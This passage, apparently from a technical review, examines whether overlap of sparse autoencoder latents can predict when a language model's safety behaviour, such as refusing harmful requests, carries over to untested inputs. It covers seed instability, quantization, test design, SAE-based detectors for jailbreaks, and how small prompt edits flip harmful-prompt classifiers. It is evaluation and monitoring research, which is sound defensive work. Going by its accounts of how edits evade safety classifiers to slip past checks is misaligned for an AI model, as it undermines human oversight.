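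The language model being tested may also differ from the one the SAEs were trained on. Six of the seven Qwen models that *Qwen-Scope* trained SAEs on are base models, which have not yet learned to act as assistants. An evaluator who applies one of these dictionaries to a chat model could miss features that developed during later training, when models usually learn to refuse. *Qwen-Scope* also left out activations with extremely large norms, which in two of the models occurred most often at the first token of a text. Comparisons that pool all token positions should leave out the first token too.

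Evidence from medicine suggests that dictionaries leave unfamiliar content in their error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries trained on clinical text. On clinical text, the general dictionaries left more error that a linear map could predict from the activations. Engels and colleagues interpret this part of the error as containing features that a dictionary could have learned but did not. Two patients' records could therefore look more alike with a general dictionary than with a clinical one.

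The FVU can serve as a warning because computing it requires no labels. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) used it this way when changing the latents of an image model to improve its classifications. If the FVU was too high, the system left the model unchanged, which avoided most of the harm on unfamiliar images and kept most of the benefit on familiar ones. An evaluator could decline to interpret the overlap for any input whose FVU is higher than that of nearly all tested inputs.

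A mismatch can also arise if developers compress the model after testing it, for example by quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied the same SAE to Gemma 2 2B before and after quantization, using the same text. Duan counted a latent as surviving if its activations before and after had a correlation above 0.9. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

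| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Latents that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

Quantized to 7 bits, the model predicted text slightly better than the original, although almost a fifth of the latents no longer behaved the same way. Duan did not test whether these changes affect refusals or other specific behaviors. But if an evaluator records active sets for tested inputs on the original model and for new inputs on a quantized one, quantization will cause part of any difference. Both sets and the test results should come from the version that users will receive.

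## Repeating the comparison with other dictionaries

Even with the right version of the language model, an overlap score depends partly on chance, because SAE training starts from random weights and a different seed leads to different latents. Two evaluators could follow the same steps with the same inputs and get different scores.

### Matching latents from two seeds

To measure how much the seed matters, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in the seed. Both had about 33,000 latents and were trained on the output of the same MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open-weight model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

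A dictionary's latents have no natural order, so the two SAEs could contain the same latents in different positions. Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \cos\!\left(w_i,\, w'_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ in one dictionary, and $w'_{\pi(i)}$ is the direction of its partner in the other. They ran the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

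Only 42% of latents were shared in the Pythia experiment, and 30% in an SAE with 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because an earlier post by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, gave 53% for what appears to be the same Pythia experiment.

Many of the other latents were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865 out of 1). Its closest available partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

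The shared fraction fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents could be active at once. It rose with longer training. Peng and colleagues found a similar decline in dictionaries for an embedding model, where 91.8% of directions matched across seeds with 512 latents, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. The largest dictionary also allowed twice as many active latents, so size may not explain the whole drop.

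### Attempts to make dictionaries more consistent

Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that much better agreement is possible. They trained several SAE designs on Pythia 160M and chose the settings that gave the most consistent dictionaries. For TopK SAEs, the average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.80.

This figure is an average similarity, so it is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is a share above a cutoff. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass a cutoff of 0.7. Rare latents were also much less consistent than common ones. The rarest, which activated at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common. An evaluator interested in rare dangerous requests may therefore need the least consistent latents.

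Two dictionaries can have low agreement even if neither is wrong. In one experiment with artificial data, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents to represent 80 known features. The learned directions had an average similarity of 0.95 with the true directions but only 0.77 with those learned from another seed. When there are more latents than features, two runs can learn different sets of directions that are about equally accurate.

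Another approach changes how the SAE chooses its active latents. An ordinary encoder estimates all activations in a single step. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the best sparse combination of directions for each input separately, both during and after training. Across two vision and two language models, this raised dictionary consistency by 17.6% and activation consistency by 35.9% over the average of six SAE designs.

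Their experiments with artificial data also show that activations can be inaccurate even when the dictionary is good. A ReLU SAE found the true directions almost perfectly, but its activations had a correlation of only 0.833 with the true ones. Recomputing the activations with a new search over the same dictionary raised the correlation to 0.975. Some differences between active sets may therefore come from the encoder, even when the dictionary contains the right directions.

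More training data helps too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of latents that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's rule for Gemma 2 2B.

| Training activations | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
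| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

Even with 5 million activations, the share of loss recovered averaged less than one percentage point below the reference. Reconstructions can therefore look good long before the latents stabilize.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, not the seed. In two of the three pairs of latents they describe, the latents have the same position in their respective dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights, and shared starting weights tend to make dictionaries more alike. In the study of attribution graphs in Pythia models, Li counted latents with a counterpart above a stricter cutoff of 0.9. After about 200 million activations, the share was 19.8% for SAEs with different starting weights and 30.0% for two with the same starting weights but a different data order. An evaluator who changes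 only the data order will probably underestimate how much dictionaries vary.

### Stable and unstable latents

A shared fraction for two dictionaries does not show whether a particular latent would appear again in a third. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated this for each latent by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. If $N$ other dictionaries are available, the estimated probability that latent $i$ reappears is

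$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j \cos\!\left(w_i,\, w_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if dictionary $k$ contains at least one sufficiently similar decoder direction, and 0 otherwise. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappears at most 5% of the time. Latents reappeared with an average probability of about 75%, which is more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's result. But the two studies used different models, and this matching rule is looser because it ignores encoder directions.

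The type of SAE made a large difference. The table gives results for dictionaries with 16,384 latents.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

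ReLU SAEs were the most stable but explained the least variance. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between ReLU SAEs, whereas Song and colleagues found the most with TopK and BatchTopK. Rare latents may explain part of this difference. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE had many of them, which lowered its average agreement.

With longer training, the share of unstable latents fell, then leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the share ranged from 0.5% to 4.2%, depending on the layer and dictionary size, but in one large dictionary for Pythia 160M it was 46.8%.

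To see how much unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of latents and measured the effect on reconstruction and next-token prediction. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four times as many unstable latents. This still did little harm, much less than removing stable latents. According to their labels, typical unstable latents responded to letter patterns, such as words that start with "wr", while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader concepts, such as "no longer" or words related to peace.

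This is a good reason to expect unstable latents to matter less for most behaviors. But the experiment measured average effects on ordinary text, which could hide a rare latent that determines whether the model refuses a particular request.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents lie mostly in a region of activation space with fewer dimensions than the one stable latents occupy, and that this region is much the same for every seed, so unstable latents are not just noise. The main directions among one seed's unstable latents accounted for another seed's unstable latents almost as well as for its own. The SAEs seem to find the same region but divide it into latents differently.

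Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in an experiment with artificial data. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds almost always recovered the other 80. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself much better than chance. The researchers do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model has this cause.

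### Whether matched latents have the same effect

An evaluator who has measured which latents in one dictionary affect a behavior might want to reuse that list with another dictionary. This requires matched latents to have the same effects, not just similar directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors.

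Li trained five ReLU SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each SAE, and found their partners in the other four with the Hungarian algorithm. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li removed the original latent's contribution and recorded the change in the model's output, $\delta$, then separately removed the partner's contribution and recorded the change $\delta'$. The error is

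$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

where the sums run over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen in training. A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. For example, a partner whose removal changes the output in the same direction but only half as much has an error of exactly 0.25.

| Setting | All pairs that passed | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 that passed |
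|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 70% | 89% |

No pair with a weaker match passed in these settings. Neither did any pair in which the second SAE had random decoder directions, or any pair Li created by shuffling partners. Matching by direction therefore finds real counterparts, but 11% to 41% of the pairs above the usual cutoff of 0.7 still had different effects.

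Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that latents from two SAEs can have identical decoder directions and never be active together, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. Latents can also have orthogonal directions and identical activity.

Li's results support comparing activity as well as direction. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine similarity of the latents' activations across all image tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. At the layer where the SAEs apply, the error is then

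$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

If two latents have the same direction and strength ($c = r = 1$) but $\rho$ is 0.8, the error is 0.4, which is above the 0.25 limit, so the pair fails. A rule that applies this limit to the formula mispredicted the result of the full test for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based only on encoder and decoder directions.

The study did not test language models, and it trained its SAEs on only 4,000 images, or about a million different activations. Given what Ghosh and colleagues found about training data, more images might have raised the pass rates. Until someone runs this test on language models, an evaluator should remeasure the effects of latents in each dictionary.

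### What has to agree between dictionaries

An evaluator compares two inputs within one dictionary, so the latents do not have to match across seeds. If a second dictionary contained completely different latents but gave every pair of inputs the same overlap, the evaluator would reach the same conclusions. Only the overlap scores, or at least their ranking, have to agree across dictionaries.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that an SAE's function stays the same if its latents change order, or if one latent's activations grow and its decoder direction shrinks by the same factor. Neither change affects the Jaccard overlap. Rescaling can change the weighted Jaccard overlap and the cosine similarity, but most SAEs prevent it by fixing the length of each decoder direction.

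However, scores can differ between dictionaries that divide the same region differently. Suppose two dictionaries trained from different seeds each have two latents in the same plane, and only the latent closest to an input's direction becomes active. The latents point at 0° and 90° in the first dictionary, and at 45° and 135° in the second.

| Directions of the two inputs | Cosine similarity | Overlap with seed 1 | Overlap with seed 2 |
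|---|---|---|---|
| 40° and 50° | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |
| 85° and 95° | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |

Both pairs of inputs are equally similar in the model, but each dictionary separates one pair and not the other. With dozens of active latents, these accidental differences partly cancel out, but how well they cancel in real dictionaries has to be measured.

No published study appears to have computed the overlap for the same pairs of inputs with dictionaries trained from several seeds and checked whether the pairs keep the same ranking. Choi and colleagues measured a related quantity, the consistency of activations, but they correlated matched latents from different seeds rather than comparing inputs. High consistency would make similar overlap scores across seeds likely, but the scores could also be similar if consistency were low.

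Other studies compare the relations between latents, or the groups that latents form, with mixed results. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measured how similar the relations between latents are in two dictionaries for Pythia 70M. The average similarity at the same layer was 0.376, on a scale where a dictionary compared with itself scores 1. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) used SAEs to find groups of related tokens (words and word pieces) in the vocabulary of Qwen3.5-2B. A dictionary with a new seed recovered 75% of the tokens on which two others agreed, compared with about 1% for unrelated groups, although the complete groups varied.

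Karne's Serbian study provides some indirect support, since the general pattern held across models even though a larger dictionary lowered all the scores. But those results are averages over hundreds of sentences, so they don't show whether the score for a particular pair would stay about the same if the dictionary were trained with a different seed.

### A procedure for several dictionaries

Since there is so little direct evidence, an evaluator has to measure the agreement for the inputs in question:

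1. Choose the input pairs, layer, token positions and rule for active latents before looking at any scores. Include paraphrases and unrelated inputs so that each dictionary has its own ceiling and floor.
2. Train about five SAEs that differ only in their starting weights. Add at least one smaller dictionary, one larger dictionary and one SAE of another type.
3. Compute the overlap of every pair in every dictionary, and correct it using that dictionary's floor and ceiling.
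4. Report the average, lowest and highest score for each pair across seeds. Report the results for other sizes and types separately, since these change the scores for known reasons, such as feature splitting.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between each two dictionaries.
6. Repeat the comparison using only stable latents.

The second step can be expensive, and public collections may not help. Gemma Scope, for example, offers SAEs of different sizes, but its developers told Paulo and Belrose that they all started from the same seed.

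Only the last step requires matching latents between dictionaries; calculating the scores does not. The Hungarian algorithm can be slow at this matching. For two dictionaries with 131,000 latents, it took EleutherAI eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbor takes much less computation, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that it identifies almost the same shared latents.

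For $n$ pairs of inputs without ties, the rank correlation (Spearman's) is

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two dictionaries. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed.

The following invented example compares a harmful English request with five other inputs. Each input activates 20 latents, of which 12 are stable. For simplicity, the scores are uncorrected.

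| Compared with | Seed 1, all latents | Seed 2, all latents | Seed 1, stable only | Seed 2, stable only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its English paraphrase | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Its Tajik translation | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A harmless request on the same topic | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A harmful request on another topic | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| An unrelated request | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

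The translation is closer to the original than the harmless request is with seed 1, but farther from it with seed 2. The difference between 0.43 and 0.38 is a single shared latent (12 instead of 11), which is too small to support a conclusion from either dictionary. An evaluator with only the first might wrongly conclude that the model treats the Tajik request like the English one, and an evaluator with only the second might wrongly conclude that the overlap reflects the topic.

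The rank correlation between the two seeds is still 0.9, because only two pairs next to each other in the ranking changed places. Including paraphrases and unrelated inputs raises the correlation, since almost any dictionary will rank them first and last. The evaluator should therefore also report how often the order changes for the comparison that matters, which here is the translation against the harmless request.

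In the example, when only stable latents are counted, the translation has the higher overlap with both seeds (0.50 versus 0.33), so the reversal came from unstable latents. If the order had also changed among stable latents, the evaluator could not have used overlap to distinguish these inputs.

Restricting the comparison to stable latents has two drawbacks. First, a few seeds are not enough to identify them reliably. A latent that reappears 75% of the time has a 32% chance of appearing in all four other dictionaries, so some latents that look stable will not be. Second, the excluded latents may include a rare one that affects the response. Before excluding them, the evaluator should remove them from the model's activations on both inputs and check that the behavior in question stays the same.

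The evaluator can also compare the inputs within the region that the unstable latents share, much as the subspace version of Aaronson and colleagues' theorem compares projections instead of individual features. To do this, the evaluator finds the main directions among the unstable latents of all seeds, projects both original activations onto them, and takes the cosine similarity. In the example with the plane, the similarity is 0.98 for both pairs of inputs, whichever seed the evaluator uses. The projection doesn't show which latents differ, but the evaluator can use it to tell whether a low overlap comes from the model or from the way one dictionary happened to divide the region.

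## Testing whether overlap predicts behavior

An overlap score can be the same in every dictionary and still fail to predict what the model does. Two requests might share 60% of their latents because both are short questions in the same chat template, even though the model refuses one and answers the other. The evaluator therefore has to check whether overlap predicts behavior on inputs whose responses people have graded before relying on it for other inputs.

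### What counts as the same behavior

The simplest measure of agreement is whether the model passes on both inputs or fails on both. When nearly all responses are acceptable, this measure is high even for unrelated inputs. If the model passes 95% of the time, two random inputs agree in $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

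Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example, an observed agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47.

A single grade also hides differences in probability. If a model refuses one request 95% of the time and another 60% of the time, one sampled response to each will show two refusals in 57% of cases. Comparing output distributions avoids this problem. A common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

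$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

If $P$ and $Q$ are next-token distributions, comparing them works poorly across languages, because an English refusal and a Tajik refusal start with different tokens. The evaluator can instead sample 20 responses to each request and compare the share of refusals.

Neither measure shows whether the model refuses both inputs for the same reason. To test that, the evaluator can make the same change inside the model on both inputs, such as switching off the latents that seem to detect harm. Suppose the refusal rate falls from 95% to 10% for an English request but only from 95% to 90% for its translation. The translation must then trigger refusal in some other way. This measure comes closest to testing for shared processing, though agreement under one intervention does not guarantee agreement under others.

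### Designing the test

The evaluator should record the overlap scores before grading any responses to the new inputs. Otherwise, they could easily try several layers, cutoffs and lists of latents and report the combination that happens to fit the grades. The evaluator can use one group of topics to choose these settings, but the final test needs topics and formats that were not used to choose them.

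Holding out whole categories of input, such as all requests about chemistry or all requests in Base64, tests whether the relationship between overlap and behavior extends to new kinds of request. A random split is not enough to test this. If a dataset contains ten paraphrases of each request, a random split puts some paraphrases of almost every request in both the training and test sets. A predictor based on overlap could then do well just by matching test requests to their paraphrases in the training set.

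Language can also create a misleading correlation. In Ivanova's experiment, the model complied with harmful requests far more often in Tajik than in English. If Tajik requests also overlap less with the tested English ones, overlap will predict compliance across the two languages, but so will the language of the request alone. The evaluator should therefore also check whether overlap predicts which Tajik requests the model refuses.

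Overlap also has to add something to cheaper measures. One way to check this is a logistic regression that predicts failure on a new input:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{fail})}{1-P(\text{fail})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 J + \beta_2 T + \beta_3 C + \beta_4 L$$

$J$ is the new input's overlap with the nearest tested input, $T$ is the similarity of their texts, and $C$ is the cosine similarity of the model's original activations. $L$ is the score from a linear probe trained on those activations to predict failure. The evaluator fits the regression with and without $J$, then compares how well the two versions predict failures on the held-out topics. If they do equally well, overlap doesn't improve the prediction, even if it correlates strongly with failure by itself.

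Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) use a similar check, the "quiver of arrows", in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They choose the best of several methods on validation data and measure its performance on separate test data. Then they repeat this with SAE methods added to the choices. The SAE is useful only if test performance rises. This guards against trying many dictionaries and reporting whichever one did best on the test data.

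### How many inputs the test needs

If the model's true failure rate on high-overlap inputs is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent inputs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this probability is 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 inputs and no failures, the limit is about 1%. One failure raises it to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 inputs without a failure.

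The calculation applies only to future inputs drawn the same way as the 300. For example, a result for ordinary users' high-overlap requests in Yoruba does not carry over to requests in Tajik, or to requests from people who search for prompts that make the model fail. The evaluator must also fix the overlap cutoff before seeing the results, because with almost any data, the evaluator could raise the cutoff until no failures remained in the sample.

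Related inputs provide less information than independent ones. Suppose the 300 inputs are 30 requests with ten paraphrases each, and failures within a group of paraphrases have a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size is

$$\frac{300}{1 + (10-1)\times 0.5} \approx 55$$

and the upper limit is then about 5% instead of 1%.

The evaluator needs a comparison group with low overlap, because a low failure rate at high overlap may have nothing to do with overlap. If the model fails on 0.5% of all inputs regardless of overlap, a sample of 300 inputs will contain no failures 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 285 inputs in each group. Detecting a difference between 1% and 2% requires about 2,300 in each. The evaluator can compute overlap for a large pool of inputs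 automatically and grade only those selected for the two groups.

### The closest existing tests

No published study appears to have measured each new input's overlap with a tested set and checked whether that overlap predicts a language model's failures. The closest work is on anomaly detectors.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built such detectors from SAE latents for six chat models. They collected about 206,000 safe examples per model and recorded the activations at the last token of the model's own response. Their simpler detector divides the safe examples into clusters and keeps the latents that are active most often overall, about 1% to 2% of the dictionary. For a new example, it finds the nearest cluster and adds up the differences from that cluster's average:

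$$s(x) = \sum_{i \in M} \lvert f_i(x) - \mu_{c,i} \rvert$$

$M$ is the set of frequent latents and $\mu_{c,i}$ is the average activation of latent $i$ in cluster $c$. A second detector learns a separate set of latents for each cluster, adjusts the SAE to fit the cluster, and uses the reconstruction error as its score. Neither detector is trained on unsafe examples.

The table shows how well each method separated safe examples from three kinds of unsafe ones: jailbreaks, hateful language and requests for harmful content. The figures are averages for the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

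| Method | Input to the method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest cluster | SAE latents | 0.904 |
| Adjusted SAE for each cluster | Activations and SAE | 0.909 |
| Gaussian mixture | Original activations | 0.903 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Original activations | 0.893 |
| Linear probe trained on unsafe examples | Original activations | 0.986 |

The SAE detectors were about as good as standard methods that don't need an SAE, but much worse than a linear probe, which had the advantage of training on unsafe examples. A detector with an average AUROC of 0.9 can still miss many unsafe examples. With a threshold that flagged 5% of safe examples in Llama 3 8B, the simpler detector caught only 45.7% of unsafe ones, compared with 90.5% for the probe.

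Harmless inputs from new sources caused a more serious problem. When Chen and colleagues added two harmless datasets absent from training, the simpler detector's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. A value below 0.5 means the detector typically rated harmless examples as more unusual than unsafe ones. The detectors' AUROC recovered to between 0.962 and 0.990 after the researchers adjusted the scores in each cluster using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. Because those examples came from the same datasets as the test, the recovery does not show how the detectors would handle another unfamiliar source.

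The result means that low overlap can indicate unfamiliar content, with no connection to failure. The study also does not test two parts of the argument. It classifies examples by the dataset they came from, so a request for harmful content counts as unsafe even if the model refuses it. Because the simpler detector considers only frequent latents, it would miss a rare latent that was inactive in testing but changes the response.

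Three other studies use SAEs to recognize unfamiliar inputs. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) models how active latents change from layer to layer on text about an approved subject, and flags text that does not fit the pattern. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) found that images of the same class tend to activate the same latents in a vision model, and used these patterns to detect unfamiliar images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) trains SAEs on several layers of an image classifier for the same purpose. All three test whether an input belongs to a familiar category, which is different from whether the model handles it correctly.

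*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* comes closer to testing for a difference in processing. It uses models fine-tuned to behave differently depending on whether a prompt mentions Alice or Bob. It fits detectors to a trusted set of prompts and measures how well each detector distinguishes Bob's prompts from Alice's. SAE latents are one of several types of input to the detectors, but the SAEs come from the base model, so they may lack latents for whatever the fine-tuning added. The name in the prompt may also make the two groups easier to separate than typical cases of unusual processing.

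Influence functions are another way to measure shared processing. They estimate how much two examples depend on the same model parameters. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses them to compare inputs, also starting from a trusted set. This is closer to comparing computations than comparing lists of active latents at one layer. An evaluator with enough compute could include this measure in the regression alongside overlap.

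An evaluator can also detect some failures from a model's latents without comparing them to a tested set. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examined GPT-2's mistakes on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A classifier that used a single latent predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.839, and one that used all 24,576 latents reached 0.933. The paper concludes that the signal comes from particular words and is already present in the original activations, so the SAE helps describe the signal but is not needed to detect it. Training these classifiers also requires known failures, which an evaluator may not have.

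### Swapping latents between languages

If two inputs share a latent and the model uses it in the same way on both, replacing its value on one input with its value on the other should make little difference. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this in five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. They gave each model 250 school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept only those it solved correctly in all six languages, between 60 and 202 per model.

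They trained TopK SAEs with 128 active latents per token and matched positions by counting backward from the end of the reasoning. Let $S$ be the set of latents active in both languages. For each latent in $S$, they replaced the value in the target language with the value from the other language. They then decoded the result and added back the original reconstruction error:

$$x' = W_{\text{dec}}f' + \left(x - W_{\text{dec}}f(x)\right)$$

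where $f'$ contains the replaced values and the bias terms cancel. Keeping the error ensures that any effect comes from the swapped latents. Finally, they ran the remaining layers and measured how much the model's prediction for the token after the reasoning changed.

The table groups the results by how many active latents the languages shared at each layer.

| Share of latents in common | Average number swapped | Most likely next token changed | KL divergence per latent |
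|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 15% | 15 | 15.2% | 0.0124 |
| 15% to 60% | 53 | 28.2% | 0.0080 |
| More than 60% | 114 | 32.5% | 0.0138 |

Swapping more latents causes more disruption, so the last column, which gives the divergence per latent, is the fairer comparison. This divergence was highest where the languages shared the most latents, whereas it would have fallen from each row to the next if higher overlap meant that latents were more interchangeable. All but one of the layers in the last group came from Gemma 3 4B, which shared 87% to 96% of its latents between languages (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.77 to 0.93). Swapping the shared latents still changed Gemma's most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer.

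One reason is that two inputs can activate the same latents at different strengths. Another is that overlap may have little to do with the content. At one layer of Gemma, substituting values from a different mathematics problem was slightly less disruptive than substituting values from the same problem in another language (0.0081 versus 0.0088 per latent), so the high overlap there was evidently not specific to the problem. Bogdanov and Huang found that many of the latents shared most consistently across languages responded to the punctuation at the end of an answer or to words that introduce an answer, such as "is" and its translations.

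They also trained a second kind of SAE to increase the overlap directly, using an extra loss term that rewarded similar activations for the same problem in different languages. This raised the similarity between languages at nearly every layer, but reduced the divergence per latent at only 39 of 78 layers. The divergence fell at all 25 layers in the two Qwen models but at none of the 16 in Gemma. An evaluator should therefore be wary of an SAE trained to give high overlap, since the score can rise without the latents becoming more interchangeable.

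The exact figures for Gemma may be unreliable because the researchers trained the SAEs on activations rescaled to a standard range but ran the main swapping experiment on unscaled ones. An SAE may activate quite different latents when its inputs have the wrong scale. In a check on rescaled activations, the number of shared latents changed, and the comparison between the two kinds of SAE gave a different result at three of the six layers with valid results. The check produced no valid swaps for Gemma. The results for the Qwen models were more stable.

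The study includes only problems that the models solved in every language, so it can't show whether overlap predicts correct answers. It does show that a model can answer correctly when overlap is low. In Llama 3.2 3B, two languages shared only 4% to 6% of their latents on problems that the model solved in all six languages. An evaluator who treated low overlap as a sign of failure would have wrongly flagged every one of these problems.

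### From changed latents to a changed decision

Mei and Ma connected changes in latents to failures of their classifiers for harmful prompts, not of the language models. The classifiers were linear and used SAE latents from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. After training, Mei and Ma froze the classifiers and edited 300 test prompts in the same ways as in their overlap experiment, such as by adding irrelevant text or a label.

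For each prompt and type of edit, they used five edited versions to find latents that repeatedly changed in the same direction, and another ten to look for failures. They called a failure recurrent if the classifier was wrong on at least two of the ten. They included only prompts that the classifier had originally labeled correctly, which left 1,524 combinations of prompt and edit type for Gemma and 1,445 for Llama.

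A classifier's margin is the distance of its score from the decision threshold, with a positive value for a correct decision. In a linear classifier, each latent's effect on the margin is its change in activation multiplied by its weight. The new margin is therefore the original margin $m_0$ minus the sum of what the individual latents take away:

$$m = m_0 - \sum_i e_i$$

Suppose a harmful prompt has a margin of 0.8. A new label in front of it changes two latents, which lower the margin by 0.5 and 0.4. The margin is now −0.1, so the classifier calls the prompt harmless. If the second latent had instead raised the margin by 0.4, the margin would be 0.7 and the classifier would still correctly call the prompt harmful, even though both latents changed by the same amounts.

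The table shows the AUROC for predicting recurrent failures from these quantities.

| Information used | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Original margin | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| Original margin and about 20 repeatedly changing latents | 0.935 | 0.958 |
| Original margin and all latents | 0.965 | 0.964 |

The unweighted average size of the latents' changes was only weakly related to the loss of margin. This is a problem for overlap scores that treat all latents alike, since they also measure how much has changed but not the effect of the change. The same change may flip the model's decision on an input close to the threshold but not on one far from it. An evaluator should therefore record how strongly the model refused a request, as well as whether it refused.

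The study provides limited evidence about new formats because the ten held-out versions used the same kinds of edits as the first five, with different details. The predictions also used each prompt's correct label, which is available in an evaluation but not when users send new requests. Restoring the selected latents to their original values corrected about 72% of the classifiers' errors, but this changed only the classifiers' inputs. Mei and Ma did not test whether the language models would refuse or comply.

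### Checking the variables the model uses

Active latents often have little influence on the output, so comparing the variables that produce an answer should predict behavior better than comparing everything that is active. The best evidence for this comes from a study that used no SAEs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B Instruct would answer correctly after the prompts changed.

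In one of their five tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had identified how the model solves this task and which parts of its activations carry the intermediate results. To check a new prompt, the researchers copy one of these intermediate results into several prompts that the model has already answered correctly. If the known mechanism still applies, the model should change its answers in a predictable way. The score is the share of cases in which it does:

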